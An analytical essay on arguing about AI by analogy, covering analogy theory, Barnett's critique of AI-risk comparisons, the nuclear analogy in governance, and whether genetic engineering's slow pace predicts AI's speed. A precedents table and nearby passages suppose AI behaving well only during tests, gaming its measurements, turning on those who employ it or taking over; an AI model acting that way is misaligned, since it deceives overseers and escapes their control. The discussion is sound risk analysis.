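Forecasts that reach years beyond the data depend partly on what people think AI resembles. Someone who compares AI to electricity expects decades of gradual adoption, while someone who compares it to the atomic bomb expects a sudden change in who holds power. Both may be right about the history, but whether it is evidence about AI depends on whether the causes of the earlier outcome are also at work in AI.

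### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy starts from a familiar case, the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives its usual form:

1. The source and the target are similar in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. So the target has that feature too, or one like it.

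The conclusion is never certain, since two things can be alike in ten ways and differ in the eleventh. A distinction the philosopher Mary Hesse drew in 1966 helps in judging how much support it has. Horizontal relations are the similarities between the source and the target. Vertical relations hold between features within each case, and the most important ones here are causal. If the shared features caused the further feature in the source, they may well cause it in the target, but if they had nothing to do with it, even many similarities give the conclusion very little support.

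In drug research, for example, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds similar in structure to morphine as treatments for spasms in 1934. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and later people showed that he was right. A drug's structure determines much of what it does in the body. A compound with a similar structure to morphine and the same unusual effect was therefore quite likely to work in the same way, but the analogy only gave Schaumann a reason to run the tests.

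The philosopher Thomas Reid made a much weaker argument in 1785, when he suggested that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth. They orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But a planet can have all these features and still be far too hot or too cold for living things. Even sunlight, the feature most clearly connected with life, isn't enough. Reid claimed only that his conclusion was "not unreasonable to think", which is about as much as the argument supports.

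The economist John Maynard Keynes sorted the features in a comparison into three groups: known similarities, known differences, and features that the source has and the target may or may not have. For AI the third group is large, and it is easy to treat an unknown as a similarity. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes how this can happen. When people line up two cases, they carry over features of the source that are connected to the structure the cases share. Psychologists call these "candidate inferences", and someone who finds a comparison apt may accept them without checking.

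An analogy is most reliable when the same equation describes both things being compared. For example, engineers can predict certain stresses in a planned structure by measuring the flow of water through a model. The closest equivalent in the debate about AI is the growth model, but the returns to research were far higher for chips than for farming. Knowing that AI research follows the same equation would help people decide what to measure, but they would still have to measure it in AI.

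### Illustration, possibility and prediction

A comparison that only explains an idea doesn't need to have much in common with AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice to explain how people might fail to switch off a fast machine in time. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence, but it makes the worry easy to understand.

Showing that something is possible takes a real case, and one can be enough. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update at the trading firm Knight Capital left old test code running on one server. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes while staff at their screens tried to work out what was wrong. This shows that a company can lose control of its software while its own engineers are watching, but not how often such failures happen or whether one could spread far beyond a single firm.

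Charles Darwin was careful about this difference. He compared natural selection with the way farmers breed animals, but in an 1860 letter he wrote that this analogy, together with what people knew about the struggle for existence and the variability of living things, made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree". He based his case on how many facts the hypothesis explained.

Prediction is the most demanding use of a comparison. Estimating how likely an outcome is requires a set of cases that were not chosen for how they turned out. Estimating how fast something will happen requires a comparison case in which the same factor limits the speed. Many people who argue about AI show that something could happen, then proceed as if they had shown that it probably will.

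The distinction also reduces the disagreement between Vinge, who pointed to the rise of humankind, and Klainerman, who pointed to the failure to create life in a laboratory. Both comparisons show something that can happen, and they conflict only if people use them to predict what AI will do.

Arguments about policy have the same structure, except that a principle takes the place of a cause. *analogy bank for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the argument that AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes do, so governments should regulate it as they regulate cigarettes. Many people would accept the principle here, that governments should regulate harmful products, but we can't infer from it which regulations would work. Warnings on cigarette packets make sense because the danger of smoking is well understood and falls mainly on the smoker, and neither is obviously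 true of AI.

### Barnett's charge that people pick analogies to fit

Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argues that writers on AI risk choose their comparisons selectively. His examples include aliens, octopuses, an engineered virus and the summoning of spirits. He doesn't object to using them to explain an idea, but he thinks they give people the impression that someone has a specific, credible model of how AI will behave, when nobody does.

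Barnett criticizes a remark by Ajeya Cotra, who compared training AI with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming for years and still attack people as an adult, however well its owners raised it. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee comparison shows AI could have dangerous goals despite good training, but he sees no reason to think it is a better guide to what will probably happen than the dog comparison. He raises the same objection to comparing AI training with human evolution rather than with what one person learns in a lifetime.

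Barnett also sees a double standard. Cotra rejected a comparison between AI and Google Maps because people wrote the code that determines what Google Maps does, whereas developers don't produce AI's behaviour that way. Barnett agrees with her, but wants people to examine the chimpanzee comparison just as critically. He would prefer them to argue directly from how AI systems work. Anyone estimating a probability from past cases should look for all the relevant ones, including those that don't fit the pattern.

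Some readers replied that analogy is unavoidable when the systems don't exist yet. Barnett had described his expectations as a simple extension of current trends, with AI systems "born directly into our society" and shaped by the people around them. One critic pointed out that this makes them sound like children, with all the reassuring associations that brings. Barnett answered that he had offered the passage as a picture, not an argument. That is fair, but the critic also had a point, because a comparison is easier to challenge when the writer makes it openly.

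Others objected to judging a comparison apart from the point it supports. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields with shaking strings, and students aren't misled, because they know which property is being compared. Another reply was that close comparisons can be riskier than remote ones. Today's language models resemble future AI so obviously that people may assume the two are alike in every way, whereas a comparison with aliens at least reminds people how little they know. Barnett doubted this, because many people associate the word "alien" with a Hollywood monster.

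The replies convincingly defend analogies that explain an idea or show that something is possible. But Barnett is right about probability, and none of the replies gives a reason to expect AI to resemble chimpanzees rather than retrievers.

But comparing AI with both animals is more useful than comparing it with either alone. Dogs and chimpanzees behave differently largely because people have bred dogs for tameness over thousands of years, while a chimpanzee raised in a house inherits the same tendencies as a wild one. Training might change an AI system as deeply as breeding changes a species, or only as much as a kind upbringing changes a chimpanzee. Developers keep the models that behave well, which resembles breeding. However, they can only select for behaviour they observe, and selection can bring unexpected traits with it. Breeders who selected silver foxes for tameness also got floppier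 ears and different coats. It takes experiments on AI to find out how deeply training changes a system, but the comparison makes clear what those experiments should look for.

### Thirteen kinds of historical precedent

People who warn of catastrophe from superintelligence also argue from historical precedents, some of which fit AI much better than others. These precedents fall into at least thirteen categories, including conquest by a stronger power, races in which everyone cuts corners, and institutions that drift from their founders' aims.

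| Warning about AI | Precedent | Cause they may share | Important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It behaves well only during tests | Volkswagen's engine software detected official tests and cut emissions while they lasted | Passing the test brings the reward, and the system can recognise a test | Engineers wrote the software to cheat, whereas an AI system would have to learn to |
| It improves a measurement instead of the thing people want | Chinese milk suppliers added melamine, which made watered-down milk pass a test for protein | The reward depends on the measurement | The suppliers already wanted money, whereas developers influence what AI pursues |
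| People can't afford to switch it off | A protocol from 1989 with no built-in security still directs most internet traffic | Removing the system would cause immediate disruption | The protocol does nothing to keep itself in use |
| It turns on those who employ it | Rome's Praetorian Guard killed emperors and once auctioned the throne | The employer depends on a force it can't overpower | The guards were people with ambitions of their own |
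| A small, capable group takes over a large society | Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire with a few hundred men | Better coordination and weapons | Disease and civil war had already weakened the empire |

The collection is strong evidence that such failures are possible. The Volkswagen case, for example, shows that testing a product doesn't always reveal how it behaves in use.

A list of armed forces that turned on the rulers they served, such as the Praetorian Guard, the Ottoman Janissaries and the Mamluks of Egypt, is weak evidence of how likely such revolts are, because the people who compiled it were looking for disasters. Suppose a historian found 50 such revolts. The list would be the same whether rulers had hired 100 comparable forces in all, and half of them revolted, or 5,000, and only one in a hundred did.

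When a comparison draws on several cases, their variety matters more than their number. Carmakers have cheated on emissions tests, schools have taught to the test, and police forces judged on arrests have made more arrests without making people safer. These organisations and their measurements differ, so the cause can't be peculiar to any one of them. In each case, somebody gains by raising a number and finds an easier way to raise it than doing the job well. Training an AI to get a high score puts it in much the same position, which is a good reason to expect similar behaviour.

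The conquests vary much less, because Cortés, Pizarro and the Norman knights were all humans who wanted land, wealth and power. AI may have no such desires. Some researchers argue that AI with almost any goal would seek resources, because resources would help it achieve that goal. They may be right, but another example of a human conqueror wouldn't be evidence for their claim.

Some comparisons lack the cause they are supposed to illustrate. The Maginot Line, France's chain of border forts, appears among precedents for the claim that strict safety tests produce deceptive AI, because the German army avoided the strongest defences and came through the Ardennes forest. That claim depends on selection, in which developers train a model and keep the versions that pass the tests. The French did not train or select the German army, so the episode shows that an opponent looks for gaps but not what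 selection produces.

### Four questions to ask of a comparison

Most comparisons with AI lead to a conclusion about speed or about long-run danger. These questions help to decide whether the source supports it:

1. Does the technology speed up its own improvement?
2. How long does one generation take?
3. What limits the results?
4. Who or what acts?

If a technology contributes nothing to research on itself, its history shows only what happens when humans do all the work. That history could be an excellent guide to AI up to now but a poor guide to AI that automates research. Even if a technology does contribute to research on itself, an explosion also requires returns to research above 1.

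Generation time can matter more than the size of each gain. Suppose two processes both improve by 10% per generation, but a generation takes 25 years in one and three months in the other. The slow process takes about 180 years to double, while the fast one takes less than two years. Anyone comparing the two has to adjust for this difference before drawing conclusions about dates.

Bottlenecks can limit both how quickly a technology improves and how quickly it spreads. A developer might produce a much better model in a few months, while a hospital takes years to change how it works. If adoption was the bottleneck for another technology, that technology can therefore be a good guide to how AI spreads but a bad guide to how quickly AI improves.

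The last question matters most for judging danger. When people make all the decisions, a tool's history is evidence of how people use it. An army or a company is a different kind of comparison, because it acts as a group but consists of people, who can refuse orders or talk to journalists. AI that chose its own actions might lack that safeguard. The answer for AI can also change. Anthropic's staff described Claude to METR mainly as an assistant, so for now comparisons with tools fit much of its work there.

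The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, which is good evidence that exponential progress can last that long. The history of chips is weaker evidence about the speed of AI software, because progress in chips depended on costly new factories, while software doesn't have to wait for a new factory before each improvement. Chips helped to design their successors, but people did most of the research and decided what to do with the results, so this history is no evidence about machines that act for themselves.

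### How metaphors enter research, law and policy

Comparisons can affect what people do about AI even when they are poor evidence about it. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas catalogues 55 of them in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI. Some are about what AI is (a brain, an alien), and others are about how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for or what harm it does. Maas doesn't try to find the correct one, since a metaphor that suits one purpose may be useless for another. He describes five points at which metaphors have an influence: the invention of a technology, the study of its effects, the setting of the political agenda, the making of policy and the decisions of courts.

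His most striking example from research is the Soviet Union. In the early 1950s, a campaign against American ideas condemned cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and researchers came to treat computers as aids to thought rather than as machines that might think. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. By then, the American defence research agency DARPA was several years into a billion-dollar programme to build "machines that think".

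It is hard to tell how much of this the metaphor caused. The same kind of campaign also attacked genetics and linguistics, so hostility to the West may explain both the rejected metaphor and the missing research. An analogy more clearly shaped research in nineteenth-century physics. Some physicists thought that atoms give off light much as tuning forks give off sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how this led them to search the spectrum for the frequency patterns of a vibrating object. The analogy was wrong, and the correct explanation came only with quantum mechanics.

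In politics, a metaphor can make one solution look natural. People who call data "the new oil" tend to treat it as the property of whoever extracts it. Calling it sunlight suggests a resource that everyone should share, and calling it labour suggests that companies owe something to the people who produce it. LawAI also links the American military's habit of treating "cyberspace" as a domain of war, like land or sea, to the creation of US Cyber Command. That is plausible, but the military had other reasons to want one, and we can't test whether it would have made the same decision without the metaphor.

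Campaigners helped to win bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines by vividly describing the injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".

Courts provide the best evidence, because judges often set out their analogies in writing. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer responsible when a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. She had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repairs caused a lift to collapse. Another refused to apply it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. The later judges worked out which feature the original decision depended on and checked whether the new case had it, as a good argument by analogy requires.

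Lawyers are now doing the same with AI. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders of the systems prefer to compare them with an inspector who measures every painting and keeps only the measurements. If courts accepted that comparison, they would be much less likely to find copyright infringement. American law also protects websites from liability for what their users post. Chatbots might share some of that protection if courts treat them like search engines, but probably not if courts decide that chatbots create their own content. In such disputes the analogy can determine who pays. But a judge may also reach a decision first and find the analogy afterwards, much as Barnett suspects that writers on AI risk do.

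An experiment can isolate the effect of a metaphor, as the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky did in 2011 with descriptions of crime. LawAI reports that calling crime a "beast" led participants to recommend tougher law enforcement, while calling it a "virus" led them to put more weight on policies resembling public health measures. Most people in the "virus" group still favoured law enforcement, but by a smaller majority. An effect like that could change the majority view only where opinion is closely divided. It is less clear whether the effect carries over to AI. People may be easier to sway on a subject they know little about, but they also hear dozens of competing metaphors for AI, which could cancel one another out.

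### The nuclear comparison in 43 works

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) examines how scholars compare AI with nuclear technology. Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found 43 pieces that met her criteria. They cover the early years of nuclear technology, rivalry between states, international agreements, and national safety rules.

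Critics of comparing AI with nuclear weapons say that the weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI software is also harder to detect and monitor than nuclear material, and private companies are developing it. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that much of the research doesn't depend on a close likeness. Some researchers borrow concepts, such as deterrence, and adapt them to AI. Others look for mistakes to avoid. After the Second World War, the Baruch Plan would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The plan failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance, which suggests that rivals will also reject an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead.

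In 2022 Ord drew another of these warnings from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the project despite its extreme security. He concluded that an AI company shouldn't put off safety work until just before it builds a powerful system and rely on secrecy to give it enough of a lead to finish. The comparison only requires that spies can steal the ideas and that rivals can use them, and both seem at least as easy with software as with bombs.

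Differences between two technologies can also show where a policy borrowed from one would need extra measures for the other. Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium, and several authors propose controlling advanced chips in a similar way. Both are physical inputs that only a few suppliers can produce. But chips aren't radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect, and anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can use it without repeating the training.

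Hatz also thinks the comparison helps by making ambitious proposals respectable. Statesmen seriously discussed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, so it seems less absurd to discuss international control of AI now. This effect would help a bad proposal as much as a good one.

The way Hatz selected the works limits what the review can show. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations. A scholar who looked at nuclear history and decided it had nothing to teach about AI would have been unlikely to qualify. So the finding that researchers get something useful from the comparison comes from a group who mostly thought it worth making. Hatz also reports a problem that affects all the works: there was only one nuclear age, and nobody knows how it would have gone under different policies.

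Hatz calls the nuclear analogy influential and documents its influence on proposals, but she doesn't measure its effect on policy. OpenAI's leaders suggested an international agency for AI modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and others have called for a new Manhattan Project. But she finds that the European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, draw on other models, including product safety law. Comparing AI to other products has a weakness too, because, as LawAI points out, product rules can miss dangers that arise during development, before there is a product to regulate.

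## Does the slow progress of genetic engineering tell us how fast AI will move?

Before AI, many people expected genetic engineering to remake humanity soon. It took decades to change medicine and farming, and it has hardly changed people at all. Perhaps AI will also move slowly, so that its dangers build up gradually and leave time to respond.

The argument that AI will also move slowly is strongest if the same cause slows both fields. The cost of reading DNA fell even faster than the cost of computing, yet new treatments came slowly, because researchers can't tell from a DNA sequence alone how a living body will react to a drug. Computing power, an input to AI, also keeps getting cheaper. But if AI's effects on the world depend on slow physical tests, even very intelligent machines will spend much of their time waiting for results, as geneticists have.

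Naam made a version of this argument years before the current language models, in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, where he and Dvorsky debated whether a fast takeoff was plausible. Naam thought "nature is against" it, and offered the analogy of drug development, a field with "exponentially slowing progress" despite better tools. Bess (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bioenhancement, and the Singularity*, treats AI and the enhancement of human bodies as parts of one transformation, which he expects to arrive "piecemeal, in untidy increments and jumps" over many decades. Bess, a historian, still thinks even four or five decades could be too little time for societies to adapt, because farming and metal tools spread over centuries.

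The biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb had a different reason to expect slow progress. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, Loeb (2015) points out that while rockets were improving, astronomers kept finding that the universe was far bigger than anyone had thought. He expected brain science to move the goal away from AI developers in the same way, since each discovery about neurons shows how much more a brain does than a chip with as many parts. That would be a serious obstacle if developers had to copy the brain. They have since built systems that write software and do research mathematics out of the simple artificial neurons Loeb had in mind. (He did predict that such networks would make whole professions obsolete.)

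The political scientist Francis Fukuyama misjudged the relative pace of information technology and biotechnology in the 1990s, when he led a study group on them and expected biotechnology to matter more. In the interview *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, he told Walker that the internet had been much more disruptive than he imagined, though he still thinks biotechnology may matter more in the long run. He expects AI's capabilities to develop very rapidly, but mainly because everybody around him seems to think so, which isn't much evidence.

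### Fifty years of genetic engineering

In 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer joined pieces of DNA from different sources and put them into bacteria, which copied them. In 1978, scientists used bacteria to make human insulin, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. Biologists made the first genetically modified plants in 1983. A modified tomato reached American shops in 1994, and farmers began planting modified soybeans on a large scale in 1996. Their share of American soybean land rose from 17% in 1997 to 68% in 2001.

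Changing patients' genes took much longer. The first approved gene therapy trial began in 1990. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a trial in Pennsylvania after his immune system reacted to the virus that carried the new gene. A French trial then gave working immune systems to children born without them, but some developed leukaemia because the inserted DNA had switched on a cancer gene. The benefits of successful treatments could also fade. Genetic Literacy Project's *Has Big Genomics lived up to its hype?* (2015) describes three trials of a gene therapy for blindness. In two of them, the benefit peaked after three years, and all the patients followed for at least five years were losing their sight again.

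CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, became a practical editing tool in 2012. Britain approved the first CRISPR treatment in November 2023, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder. Doctors take stem cells out of the patient, edit them, destroy those still in the body with chemotherapy, and put the edited cells back. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare and often fatal liver disorder with an edit designed for him alone, which took about six months to develop.

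| Use of genetic engineering | Starting point | First approval | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human insulin from bacteria | Recombinant DNA, 1973 | 1982 | 9 |
| Modified food crops | First modified plants, 1983 | 1994 | 11 |
| Gene therapy | First approved trial, 1990 | China 2003, Europe 2012, US 2017 | 13 to 27 |
| CRISPR treatment | CRISPR as an editing tool, 2012 | 2023 | 11 |
| Inherited changes to people | First edited human embryos, 2015 | None | |

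The starting points aren't equivalent, so the last column is only a rough guide. But it does show that genetic engineering progressed at different speeds in different applications. Bacteria can divide in under an hour, and crops grow in a season. Insulin was also already known to work, because diabetics had injected animal insulin since 1922. Gene therapists had to find out whether their treatment worked at all, and they could only do so by treating people and waiting.

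Heritable genetic engineering has progressed most slowly. Walker counted three children born from edited embryos, all in China, in 2018 and 2019. Fukuyama thinks more will follow because embryo editing is "such an obvious path" for a rich and ambitious person, but for now the barriers are high.

In 2026, gene editing is an approved treatment for a few rare diseases, but common illnesses remain mostly out of reach. People who hope to remake humanity still describe it as a future project. In May, Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026) profiled the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looking for a way to make AI safe. He decided that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough to find one, and the article asks whether "super babies" could do better. That plan makes sense only to someone who already expects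 AI to be slow. Such a baby born in 2026 would be six when the Metaculus community expects the first general AI system, and about 24 by the median date of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

### Why cheap sequencing did not bring cheap medicines

The Human Genome Project, which read the whole of human DNA, ran for 13 years. According to *Managing risks in drug discovery*, the first sequence took more than ten years and three billion dollars, but sequencing later came to take a few days and cost about a thousand dollars. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) puts the 2001 cost at more than $100 million, but that is for sequencing one genome, not for the whole project. Even from that lower figure, the price has fallen about a hundred-thousandfold.

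Kurzweil foresaw how quickly the Human Genome Project would finish. When it had sequenced 1% of the genome, critics thought it would take centuries. *Something Like Fire*, in City Journal, quotes his reply that 1% is "only seven doublings from 100 percent". Seven doublings multiply 1% by 128, which is enough to cover the whole genome. The amount sequenced kept doubling every year, and the project finished about seven years later.

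The forecasts about medicine did much worse. In 2000 Francis Collins, who led the public project, predicted "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20 years (SciTechDaily, 2020). Ten years later, he told *Nature* that the consequences for medicine had "thus far been modest" (Medical Xpress, 2010). In 1996 a journalist imagined that by 2020 a doctor would find a genome card in a confused patient's wallet, look up the fault and send him for gene therapy. Berkowitz (2020), in *Why Sequencing the Human Genome Failed to Produce Big Breakthroughs in Disease*, reports that nobody carries such a card. He attributes this to biology, since most common diseases have many causes and no single gene to repair.

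The same thing happened across the drug industry. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists improvements in the industry's tools. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster after the 1970s. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. The cost of testing those molecules against proteins fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. Yet the research cost of each new drug, after inflation, doubled about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a nearly hundredfold increase. Scannell had named this pattern Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

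Scannell and Bosley's explanation is based on how researchers choose drugs. Researchers start with a huge number of molecules, score them on a cheap test, such as how well each one sticks to a protein, and then test the best ones in animals and then in people. Success depends on how well the cheap test's scores correlate with the final results in patients, which Scannell and Bosley call the test's predictive validity. In their model, a change of 0.1 in this correlation can matter as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many molecules.

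A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose test scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, and a company picks the molecule with the highest score. The table shows that molecule's average true quality, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Molecules tested | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

Testing ten times as many molecules with the worse test raises the result from 1.62 to 1.93. The better test gives a slightly higher result than that with only the original thousand. If companies made their tests ten times cheaper but also slightly less like a human patient, they could easily end up no better off.

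Scannell and Bosley suggest that this happened, partly because good tests become less useful once they have led to good drugs. Testing an antibiotic on bacteria in a dish predicts very well whether it will kill the same bacteria in a patient, so researchers found good antibiotics early and the field then became less attractive to companies. The diseases that remain are those for which nobody has a good test, such as Alzheimer's. This is a hypothesis, and there are other possible explanations. Regulators also became stricter, and a new drug has to beat the good, cheap ones that already exist.

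Eroom's law also no longer reliably describes the present. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), which Scannell himself co-wrote, found that the number of new drugs per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then rose somewhat. Recent medical reviews still describe the decline as continuing.

The explanation for Eroom's law is more useful for thinking about AI than the trend itself. Like drug developers, AI developers screen many ideas with inexpensive tests before a final, larger one. They screen with small training runs, and the final test is a large run. But a large run produces results within months, whereas a drug candidate can spend a decade on the way to approval and then fail. AI developers also have decent evidence that small runs predict the results of large ones for many kinds of change. Eroom's law would be a good guide to AI research if small runs stopped being predictive and developers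 had thousands of promising ideas that they could only test with large runs.

### How long a generation takes

Drug development was slow because of testing. Human enhancement is slow both because of testing and because people take so long to grow up.

An AI model can begin helping with its successor in the week its training ends. Biotechnology also improves itself in places. The enzymes in sequencing machines, for instance, are products of genetic engineering, and sequencing is where progress was fastest. But correcting a gene in a patient's blood cells doesn't make the patient better at editing genes. Someone whose parents chose or edited her genes for intelligence might be better at it if she became a geneticist, but she would start work about 25 years later.

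*Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues the opposite. It describes gene editing as roughly the closest an organism can get to "recursively editing its own source code", and suggests that humans could reach a fast takeoff before machines do. If both are on the same curve, "it only matters who gets started first". But they can't be on the same curve if each round of improvement takes 25 years in humans and months in machines, and a 25-year head start would put humans only one round ahead.

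Embryo selection has the best published estimates of any form of enhancement. A couple going through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) produces several embryos, a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA, and the couple picks the one with the highest genetic score for some trait. As with drugs, the gain depends on how many candidates there are and how well the score predicts the trait.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ under favourable conditions. They assumed that scientists would know nearly all the relevant genes. The combined effect of these genes varies between one couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. Many couples get fewer than ten embryos, but the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 11.5 points. The gain rises only to 18.8 points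 with 100 embryos and 24.3 with 1,000.

Real genetic scores are far less accurate. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that the top-scoring embryo would be about 2.5 IQ points above the couple's average. They also studied large families with grown children, and the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them. Companies now claim more. The *Guardian* reported in October 2024 that Heliospect was promising a gain of over six points. Figures like these come from testing the scores on adults, and the children whose parents used the scores are still too young to show whether they work as advertised.

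| Process | Gain per round | Length of a round | Rounds in a century | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best embryo, scores as of 2019 | About 2.5 IQ points | 25 years | 4 | About 10 points |
| Best of ten, nearly all genes known | 11.5 IQ points | 25 years | 4 | At most 46 points |
| New AI model | No agreed unit | About 3 months | 400 | Unknown |

The totals for embryos assume that the gains are additive, and nobody can give a total for AI. The length of an AI round is easier to estimate. The three unreleased Anthropic models in METR's assessment came a month or two apart, but training a model from scratch can take three months or more, so a round takes roughly three months on average.

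If each round takes three months, 25 years contains 100 rounds. If each model were only 1% better than the last, the hundredth would be 2.7 times as good as the starting model. To keep up, enhanced humans would have to become 2.7 times as good in a single generation. At 10% per round, the figure is nearly 14,000. We shouldn't expect AI to gain 10% every round for 25 years, because ideas get harder to find. The calculation shows only that we can infer little about AI's speed from the pace of genetic engineering, which has barely completed one round. Ord's theorem on generation times shows that short rounds don't guarantee a singularity.

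Biologists may find a way to select embryos over many generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. If they could turn an embryo's cells into eggs and sperm, they could make new embryos from them, select the best and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom thought that ten generations of this might add up to 130 IQ points. Researchers have grown working eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice, but the method is not available to human patients. Even if it were, the resulting child would still need about two decades to grow up before she could improve the method, so one round of improvement would achieve much more, but the next would not come sooner.

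A commenter on *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence* pointed out that after a generation or two, genetically enhanced humans might design an AI that overtakes their own "slow generation by generation" progress, in which case the takeoff would still happen in machines.

Generation time affects danger as well as speed. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* compares AI with genetically engineered people, who would eventually be smarter than everyone else and better at persuading and deceiving. Barnett expects that these people would mostly work within existing institutions rather than try to overthrow them, and he expects the same of AI. This is quite believable for engineered people, in large part because they would arrive slowly. The first few would spend twenty years with parents and teachers, and their neighbours would have time to notice if something had gone wrong. A developer can run a million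 copies of a new AI model in the month it finishes training, so the comparison doesn't show that AI would behave the same way, though Barnett may still be right that it would.

### Hsu's IQ of 1,000

The physicist Stephen Hsu thinks the gains from genetics could be much larger. In Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, he argues that thousands of places in our DNA affect cognitive ability, each only slightly. Improving all of them at once would raise it by about 100 standard deviations, "corresponding to an IQ of over 1,000".

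The figure comes from simple statistics. If 5,000 places in the genome matter equally and each person has two copies of each, a person's score is like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. The average is 5,000 heads, and the standard deviation is only 50, because heads and tails mostly cancel out. Someone with 10,000 heads would be 5,000 above average, or 100 standard deviations. No such person has ever lived, because the chance is far too small even among all the humans there could ever be.

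That calculation assumes that each favourable variant would add the same amount in a person who already had thousands of others. Geneticists measure these effects in ordinary people, who are all within a few standard deviations of the average, so nobody knows what happens at ten standard deviations, let alone 100. Breeders have taken animals well outside their original range. Chickens bred for meat in 2005 weighed over four times as much at eight weeks as an unselected 1950s strain on the same feed. So Hsu is right that a population's present range isn't a hard limit. But fast-growing chickens also have bad legs and weak hearts, and a commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that there is a "genetic intelligence-dial" that can be turned up without affecting anything else.

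An IQ of 1,000 also has no clear meaning, because IQ scores rank people against a population. A score of 145 means doing better than about 999 people in 1,000. No test could give a score of 1,000, and there is no population in which to rank someone who had one.

Scientists would also have to identify the variants that cause differences in intelligence, rather than nearby variants that people tend to inherit with them, and then make thousands of edits in one embryo without a serious mistake. Hsu expected identifying the variants to become much easier within about a decade, once researchers had data from around a million genomes. A 2022 study of years of schooling in three million people produced a genetic score that explains 12% to 16% of the differences in schooling, and part of that reflects family background rather than the effect of a person's own genes. Much larger studies that measure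 intelligence directly might do better.

Even if Hsu is right about the ceiling, we can't infer much about speed from it. He acknowledges that most people would expect machines to improve faster, since it seems harder to modify a living species "one generation at a time". He answers that direct editing allows bigger steps. That would make each generation's gain much larger, but the first people with such edits would still need to grow up.

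### Where AI still has to wait

The comparison holds up much better for uses of AI outside a computer. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* gives 10 to 15 years as the usual time for bringing a drug to market, and about one in ten of the drugs that enter human trials gets approved. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, including four before human trials. If AI made the work in those four years ten times faster, the total would fall to 8.4 years. AI that picked better drugs would help more. If two in ten were approved instead of one, the industry would get twice as many medicines from the same number of trials.

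So far, the evidence fits the more modest possibility. A 2024 analysis by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that drugs discovered with AI passed phase I trials, which mainly test safety, 80% to 90% of the time, well above the usual rate. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, which is close to the usual rate. Only about ten drugs had got that far, so the second figure could easily change. Still, Scannell and Bosley would expect this pattern if AI has become good at designing molecules but no better than anyone else at predicting which ones will help patients.

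The best example is rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and says it got from the protein to a molecule ready for safety studies in about 18 months. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. This is encouraging, but it came about six years after the project began, and the trial was too small and short to get the drug approved.

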